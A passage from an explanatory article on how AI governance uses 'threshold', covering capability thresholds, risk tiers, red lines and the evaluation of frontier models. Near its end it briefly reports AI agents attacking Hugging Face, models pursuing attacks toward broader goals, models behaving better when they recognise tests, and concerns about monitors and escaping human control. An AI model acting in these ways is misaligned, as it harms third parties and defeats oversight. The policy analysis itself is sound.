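# What "threshold" means in AI governance: capability thresholds, risk tiers, deployment criteria and magnitudes of harm

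## What a threshold is and the different things AI policy calls by that name

A threshold is a point fixed in advance at which a different rule or action applies. Developers and governments use thresholds to decide, before a powerful AI model exists, what they will do about it. A developer may promise tighter security for any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A legislature may impose requirements on any model trained with more than a given amount of computing power. Developers publish most of their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which are documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models.

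*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit held at the AI Action Summit in France, opens with two everyday thresholds: the number of hot days that make a heatwave and the point at which rising water becomes a flood. Everybody knows roughly what these measure. AI policy uses the same word for a test score, a probability, a condition for release, an amount of computation and a death toll, so readers have to find out what a given threshold measures and what happens when it is reached.

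### The Seoul commitment

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

That request combines four things. Suppose a model might guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A developer can test whether the model has that ability. The developer needs a different test to find out whether the model's safeguards, here request filters and account checks, would stop the novice. The likelihood that somebody tries, succeeds and causes an outbreak depends on people and laboratories far outside the company. Whether that likelihood is acceptable is a value judgement, which no test can settle.

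A closing note lets signatories define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Two companies can therefore both keep the promise even if their thresholds can't be compared.

Later paragraphs fit some of these choices better than others. The companies also promised to develop or deploy a model further only if "residual risks", those that remain after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards could not achieve this. A safeguard can bring a risk back below a threshold, but it generally leaves the model's ability unchanged. For example, a filter on a public chatbot has no effect on a stolen copy of the model. A company that defines its threshold as an ability therefore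 needs a second standard for the remaining risk. A company that defines its threshold as a risk can follow the text literally, but it needs an estimate of that risk.

The phrase "would be deemed" also does not specify who decides. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of the agreement, wrote that each company's framework would set out the thresholds at which that company would judge risks intolerable. This is a natural reading, since each company writes its own framework. But the companies also agreed with the UK and Republic of Korea governments to take input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they decided. The text does not specify whose judgement prevails if a company and those actors disagree.

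Other people almost immediately used different names for the thresholds. In the UK government's press release for the launch, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, called them "red lines" past which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. In the same release, Yi Zeng of China's Center for Long-term AI spoke of "risk thresholds".

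A day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations. The companies' thresholds marked where a severe risk became intolerable, whereas the ministers planned to put theirs where risk became severe, and left open whether a severe risk might still be worth taking. The ministers also listed defining dangerous capabilities as a separate task. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* merged the two tasks, saying that countries would develop "shared risk thresholds", which included agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used "red lines" in the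 headline and "risk thresholds" in the text.

The term was already used loosely before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had recommended that companies set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be ready to pause if those mitigations were missing. Many developers now call much the same arrangement "capability thresholds".

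### Hazard, harm, likelihood and risk

Safety engineers outside AI separated most of these ideas long ago. Two international standards supply the usual vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is for committees that write product-safety standards. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is for organisations of any kind, and a committee is now drafting a third edition of ISO's *Risk management* to replace it. The terms that matter for thresholds are these:

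- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An outbreak of disease is a harm.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. A model that gives good advice on growing pathogens is a hazard even if nobody ever asks it.
- **Severity** is how bad the harm is if it comes about.
- **Likelihood** is the chance that something happens. ISO allows people to express it in words or in numbers, and to reach it by measurement or by judgement.
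- **Risk**, in Guide 51, is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.
- A **safeguard** is anything that removes a hazard or lowers a risk. ISO/IEC's term is "risk reduction measure", and ISO's nearest term is "control".
- A **proxy** is something people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. Neither standard has an entry for it, though the practice is common.

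Product regulators use all of these. The *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from the UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, describes a four-category severity scale, from injuries treatable with first aid to lasting ill health or death. It also notes that some regulators use the likelihood that a business is breaking the rules as a proxy for the likelihood of a hazard.

The two standards define risk differently. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. An AI company could follow that definition by managing the risk of a lawsuit or a late launch. ISO/IEC ties risk to harm, as most writers on AI thresholds do. The difference matters when a company reports that its "risk" is acceptable without saying to whom.

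Guide 51 also breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the pathogen model, exposure depends on who can access it, the hazardous event is somebody succeeding with its help, and the chance of limiting the harm depends on police, doctors and vaccines. A better model mainly changes the chance that somebody succeeds. Someone who knows only what the model can do therefore lacks most of what they need to estimate the probability of harm. Knowing the safeguards as well is still not enough, because a control may not have the effect its designers assumed, as ISO warns.

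The limit is a level of tolerable risk, which ISO/IEC defines as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It treats "acceptable" as a synonym and says committees should review the level when new technology or knowledge makes further reduction affordable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes the same view of AI, arguing that deciding how safe is safe enough involves a value judgement. It adds that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide that judgement.

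### Five thresholds at one reservoir

Suppose that a dam holds back a reservoir above a town. The figures that follow are invented.

- The operators call in extra staff when the forecast shows more than 80 millimetres of rain in two days. Forecast rain is a proxy for the water that will reach the dam.
- An alarm sounds when the water stands 40 metres deep at the dam wall. This is a trigger.
- The manual tells staff to open the gates at 42 metres, provided the river below has room for the flow. This is an operating criterion, a condition that must hold before someone acts.
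- The regulator tolerates a chance of failure of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. This is a risk limit.
- The law puts any dam that could flood more than 1,000 people in its strictest class. This dam could flood 4,000. Both numbers are magnitudes: they give the size of the disaster and leave out its likelihood.

An engineer could correctly call each of these a threshold, but they are not interchangeable. The rainfall forecast cannot stand in for the water level, because after a dry summer the ground may soak up 80 millimetres of rain and the reservoir will barely rise. The water level, in turn, doesn't show the condition of the dam. The alarm goes off at 40 metres whether the dam is intact or cracked, although a cracked dam is far more likely to fail. The risk limit helps the regulator decide whether to license the dam, but the operator can't use it during a storm because the gauge measures metres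 of water, not the yearly chance of failure.

The magnitude can change while everything else stays the same. If new houses in the valley raise the number of people in the water's path from 4,000 to 12,000, the instrument readings at the dam don't change. But at the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of people flooded each year rises from 0.4 to 1.2. To keep it at 0.4, the regulator has to tighten the limit to 1 in 30,000.

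The five are connected. With long rainfall records and a well-tested model of the structure, engineers can work back from the yearly limit to the depth at which the gates should open. That depth is right only if the records and the model are right, and as the dam ages, the same depth may no longer give the same yearly chance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records a discussion in which several participants raised this problem for AI, where people have to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds without a settled method.

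### The senses in AI policy

All five kinds of threshold in the reservoir example have counterparts in AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body for developers of advanced models, distinguishes compute, capability, risk and outcome-based thresholds. A developer using an outcome-based threshold names outcomes it regards as intolerable, describes scenarios that would lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), for providers of general-purpose AI models, adds risk tiers and acceptance criteria. The table adds the remaining senses in common use.

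| Sense | What someone measures | Unit | Before or after safeguards | Who sets it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | Training compute, or the developer's revenue | Computing operations; money | Before; safeguards play no part | Legislators and regulators | Legal duties begin to apply |
| Alert threshold | Performance on tests of a dangerous ability | A test score | Usually before | Developers | Closer testing, and work on safeguards begins |
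| Capability threshold | What the model can do | A level described in words | Before, on one reading; on another, ability and safeguards together | Mostly developers | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
| Outcome-based threshold | Whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that ends in a named outcome | A judgement for each scenario | Depends on the framework | Developers | Mitigation, or no release |
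| Risk tier | Usually ability, sometimes with estimates of risk | Ordered bands | Depends on how the bands are drawn | Developers, under the EU Code | The response assigned to that band |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | Probability, over a period, of harm of a given size | After, where it governs release | Developers or governments | More safeguards, or the project stops |
| Acceptance criterion | Whether the remaining risk satisfies a stated condition | Satisfied or not | After | Developers, under the EU Code | Training or release goes ahead only if it is satisfied |
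| Red line | A capability, behaviour or use | Present or absent | Irrelevant in the strict sense; some authors allow for safeguards | Disputed | Prohibition or a halt |
| Harm magnitude | Size of the harm if it happens | Deaths; money | Neither; the figure describes the harm, whatever the model | Legislators or developers | The harm counts as severe and other rules come into play |

Training compute is a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum explains that it is used because models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. The Forum therefore recommends using compute at most as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. It considers capability a proxy too, though one more closely tied to risk.

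People often take the name from one row of the table and the number from another. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site about the EU's AI Act, discusses the "systemic risk threshold" of 10^25 floating-point operations. That figure measures the total number of elementary calculations in training, not risk. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the commentary argues that the Commission should give providers a quick way to contest that presumption. It also suggests that the Commission look at thresholds that take account of capability.

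A threshold on test scores can be relabelled as a risk threshold in the same way. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it reported stronger results on cyberattack tasks and wrote that the model "has passed our early warning alert threshold". Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* presented this as a case of models "nearing established risk thresholds". Google was reporting test performance and gave no probability of harm. Like the alarm at 40 metres, this kind of alert is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence about the chance of harm.

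Outside assessors have to follow each company's labels. In its review of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one in which capability levels decide when the developer must have a mitigation plan or suspend deployment. For misuse, the framework defines those levels in words rather than numbers, according to how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning how much it improves a person's success over the tools they already have. The Institute describes another framework as using "risk thresholds", which depend on what a model can uniquely do. On that description, risk thresholds still partly measure a model's ability, compared with what people could do without it, and do not specify a probability of a given number of deaths.

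### The definitions in the OECD and GovAI survey

The fullest attempt to put agreed wording in front of experts came from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and Oxford, asked 166 experts about 98 statements and gave them a set of definitions first. Risk was the combination of the probability and severity of harm, as in Guide 51. A threshold was a "predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". Four particular kinds followed:

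- a risk threshold, in terms of the probability and severity of harm;
- a capability threshold, in terms of model capabilities and adequate mitigations;
- red lines, in terms of model capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigations;
- a training compute threshold, in terms of the computational resources used to train a model.

The general definition fits some of these better than others. A red line marks a capability that no mitigation would make acceptable, so adding mitigations past it does not help. When a model passes a compute threshold, the first step most people propose is more scrutiny, which may show that the model needs no new mitigation.

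Schuett and colleagues warned in two of the entries that "capability threshold" has no universally accepted definition and may be confusing. Some practitioners use it for a capability paired with the mitigations it calls for, while others use it for the capability alone and treat mitigations as the response. If the pathogen model's filters are good enough, its developer can say under the first definition that the model has not crossed the threshold. Under the second, the model crossed it when it acquired the ability, and the filters are the developer's response. Most respondents wanted companies to disclose when a model exceeds a threshold, so the definition determines whether this company has anything to disclose.

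The warning about "red lines" is that the term has no universally accepted definition. The red lines in Barnes's statement at Seoul apply where adequate mitigation is missing, whereas those in the survey apply whatever the mitigation. A government that agreed to "red lines" without defining them would not know whether it had agreed to a prohibition or to a requirement for safeguards. Schuett and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their results, partly because respondents may have understood the key terms differently.

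A footnote in the survey paper lists risk acceptance criteria, risk tolerance, risk appetite and risk tiers as further near-synonyms. According to the paper, some scholars see conceptual differences among these terms, while others treat them as mostly the same. The international vocabulary for risk management distinguishes several of them. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces ISO's text unchanged, risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Risk tolerance is the readiness of an organisation or an interested party to bear the residual risk to achieve its objectives. Risk criteria are the terms of reference against which someone evaluates a risk, and risk acceptance is an informed decision to take a risk. A threshold in a safety framework is closest to a risk criterion, while appetite and tolerance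 are attitudes that might lead a company to choose one criterion over another.

In that vocabulary, an organisation can have its own "risk tolerance", whereas "tolerable risk" in Guide 51 depends on the values of society. A company that promised at Seoul to say which risks would be "intolerable" could have meant either. It may be ready to bear a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse.

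## Capability thresholds: the view that dangerous abilities should trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Developers use this kind of threshold more than any other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and finds capability thresholds in all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA.

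The case for capability thresholds is mainly that developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before it causes harm. For example, they can check whether it gives useful advice on growing pathogens before anyone outside the company has used it. Safeguards against biological and cyber attacks can also take a lot of time and money to build. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to set thresholds before they develop a model, so that everyone involved can prepare. It warns that without thresholds, companies may make safety decisions ad hoc. The Forum also says that ability is easier to measure than the probability of harm, but concedes that a developer who looks only at ability may miss how people will use the system after release.

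An if-then rule should also keep developers from adding safeguards too early. Filters on biology questions hinder students and vaccine researchers, and strict security slows a company's own staff. Under such a rule, a developer accepts these drawbacks only when a model has abilities dangerous enough to justify them.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to add the required safeguards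 and test again to confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones.

Anthropic has also had to correct a threshold that it set too low. Its first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running. According to the changelog in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that this ability, at the level first described, did not justify those safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", at which it would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards.

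### From threat model to safeguards

A developer begins with a threat model, which is a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe. METR found three routes in most of the frameworks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. For each route, Google DeepMind defines its threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause a catastrophe that way. If novices can easily find written recipes for a pathogen but usually fail in the laboratory, the relevant ability is solving laboratory problems, and a model that can only repeat textbook material would fall short of the threshold.

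The developer then describes the ability, usually in words. Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions because they are flexible and because people still understand AI risk poorly. xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores.

The next step is testing. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists several kinds of test. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials typically compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the card lists two, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. The remaining tests were automated.

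A test understates the danger if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, a task researchers call elicitation. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some tests in the policy's first year had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It judged that a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

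A model can also improve between rounds of tests, so developers may set an alert threshold below the level that worries them. Google reported an alert of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap should cover both how much a model may improve before the next round and how much the tests may understate its ability. In an invented example, experts associate the dangerous ability with a score of 80, a model may gain up to 15 points between rounds, and weak elicitation may understate its score by up to 10. The alert should then be set no higher than 80 − 15 − 10 = 55. If it were set at 70, a model could score 69 without triggering it, have a true score of 79, and reach 94 by the next round.

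Nobody has reliable values for these margins. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. In the same revision, it lengthened the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The longer interval may have improved each round, but it also gives a model more time to improve between rounds, which calls for a wider margin.

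After an alert, somebody still has to decide whether the model has the ability by weighing the test results, the weaknesses of the tests and the opinions of specialists. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or set off the safeguards too soon. The new requirement puts the burden of proof on the people who want to treat the model as safe, but it also relies more on their judgement.

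The developer may conclude that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence cannot rule it out. Companies often treat the last case as if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) says the company could not rule out that Opus 4 could give novices significant help with weapons. Anthropic released the model with its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then in development, might have reached OpenAI's highest level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company applied its strictest security to work on Astra for that reason. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that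 conclusion would have delayed the extra security by more than three weeks.

The argument for this practice is that unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. If Opus 4 did not need the added safeguards, some users had to put up with unnecessary filters. If it did need them, releasing it without them could have helped someone make a weapon. But as models improve, a developer may be unable to show that any new model falls below a threshold, and the finding would then no longer distinguish one model from another. Anthropic was close to this point in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which made the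 exact finding less important.

The last step is to add the safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security against theft of the model. METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks had measures against theft, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

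### The definitions compared

Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026. OpenAI's High and Critical levels come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" that framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described as a rewrite. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It does not appear to have replaced version 2 by then. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, the table uses the wording that METR collected in December 2025.

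| Company | Level | Operative words on chemical and biological threats | What they mainly refer to | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The person helped | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | An ability | Protections at least as strong, over more uses |
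| OpenAI | High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with known threats | The person helped | Safeguards before release, security controls during development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a threat without human intervention | The person helped, or an ability | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale" | A consequence | Mitigation |
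| Microsoft | High | "Meaningful uplift" to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | The person helped | Decisions on mitigation and release |
| Microsoft | Critical | The same for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | The person helped | Decisions on mitigation and release |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" (its general definition) | A consequence | Appropriate safeguards |

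CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

"Critical" means something different at almost every company, so a headline that a model has "reached critical" is hard to interpret unless it names the company. OpenAI uses the term for its upper level, which requires safeguards even if the company never intends to release the model. Amazon uses it for the point at which safeguards begin, which is closer to OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Meta uses "critical risk threshold" for the point at which it stops developing a model if it cannot mitigate the risk.

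The companies also classify people's skill differently. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which would seem to include the same graduate. Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled person is someone with a STEM education. A model that gives such a graduate substantial help with a known weapon would probably reach Anthropic's CB-1 and the High level at both OpenAI and Microsoft. If it also greatly lowered the barriers for people with little skill, Microsoft would raise it to Critical, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have no reason to change its level.

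Companies also need a baseline against which to measure a model's help. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines are useful because if a company compared each model only with its predecessor, small improvements could add up to a large danger without ever triggering a safeguard. But the choice of year affects the result, since advice that a 2023 chatbot could already give counts towards OpenAI's threshold but not towards CB-2.

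The last difference is the hardest to reconcile. An expert panel can judge whether a model does the work of a scarce specialist, and a trial can show whether novices do better with the model's help. Neither is enough to establish "expected harm at severe scale", which also depends on attackers and defenders outside the company. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a capability level, but the definition, read literally, requires an estimate of risk.

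### Anthropic's findings on CB-1 and CB-2

Until 2026 Anthropic called its weapons thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The change from CBRN-4 to CB-2 was larger. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. To reach CB-2, a model must let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, all the way from designing a weapon to deploying it. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

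In the June 2026 system card that covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions that year for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The Mythos 5 card also contains the opinion that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with the CB-2 finding only because Anthropic distinguishes between helping experts and replacing them. A model might save a team months of work without removing its need for a specialist. No test score marks the point at which substantial help becomes a substitute, so Anthropic had to make a judgment. Under the old CBRN-4 wording, which required only substantial uplift, the same opinion would have come much closer to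 a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

There are also fewer automated tests for the higher threshold. The contents list of the Mythos Preview card shows several automated evaluations relevant to CB-1 and one relevant to CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, pointed out that the finding depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. To its authors' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design exercise that Anthropic had introduced in May 2026 with an earlier model. Evaluations by experts may well be the best evidence on whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow, expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat.

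The finding had less effect on users than its wording suggests. The news site gentic.news noted that Anthropic introduced safeguards for both kinds of weapon, although it had found that only CB-1 was met. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users of Fable 5 to an older model. gentic.news also argued that companies will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold when the evidence is hard to gather, and proposed intermediate warning levels. Anthropic's decision to add safeguards anyway weakens the charge that it used the finding to avoid them, but intermediate levels would have made those safeguards mandatory rather than voluntary.

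### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has had even more difficulty with its threshold for AI research, which addresses the worry that AI systems could speed up their own development until every other danger arrives faster than people can prepare for it. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably in part because research has been automated.

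Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings a gain of about 81. This is a much higher bar than doubling the annual gain to 18. It also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

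The definition also requires the company to "observe or expect" a rate twice what it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than the threshold factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from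 2, a difference of 1.5 percent.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. This "capability threshold" can therefore be met even if no existing model has the required ability.

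Allowing a finding of this kind makes sense because by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders have little to check. Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

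### Vague wording and moving thresholds

Critics can fairly object that words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. But it argues that specific methods go out of date quickly, so a precise rule might soon specify the wrong ones.

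A numerical limit would not necessarily solve this. In late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published came from internal code that outsiders could not use to check them. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models with the same figure could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a weapon.

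A related complaint is that companies move thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, shortly before it published its finding on Mythos 5, and changed its AI research threshold in April and July. The July change made the threshold harder to cross by excluding steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that whatever was holding progress back might continue to offset the help from AI, in which case no runaway acceleration would follow. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

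This reasoning is defensible, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing its threshold could have made the same argument. Anthropic declared the revised threshold met four months later, just before its stock market listing, which is some evidence against that motive. The revisions to CB-2 have had no comparable test.

OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but objected that no societal response could cope with the extreme level OpenAI had previously called Critical. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared among the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier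 Governance Framework*, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic answered the broader complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when it has moved a threshold and can object, but they can't prevent the change.

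### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability thresholds also leave out how a model tends to behave. Two models may be equally good at breaking into computers, but one may do it only when a user asks, while the other does it unprompted to finish a task. This difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios then reported growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially when their safeguards are lowered.

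Capability thresholds don't measure a model's inclination to cause harm, and how much this matters depends on the threat. Ability is a sensible thing to watch for deliberate misuse, because the attacker supplies the intention and may find a way around the model's refusals. The case is even clearer for a stolen model, because the thief can retrain it. When the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, ability shows only what the model could do if it tried.

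Developers have responded by adding evidence about behaviour. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, where a model's aims differ from those its developer intended. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes misalignment applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that can access sensitive assets and have at least a moderate capacity to act independently and deceptively. A model can cross this threshold without any sign of bad intentions. Its behaviour matters afterwards, when Anthropic has to argue that the model is unlikely to carry out sabotage.

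In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), that argument combines claims about ability and behaviour. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about carries little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is a serious weakness in the evidence about behaviour, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

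OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and measures how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its leaders, Altman and Brockman, still want to keep limits on ability. According to InfoCom, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They would therefore let a developer pass the first limit only by meeting criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

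## Risk thresholds and red lines: the view that thresholds should mark what is not tolerated

People worry about a model's dangerous abilities because those abilities could lead to harm, so some researchers want thresholds to mark what people will not tolerate. They propose either risk thresholds, which a developer can meet by adding safeguards, or strict red lines, which apply regardless of safeguards.

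### The argument for limiting risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI argue in detail for risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

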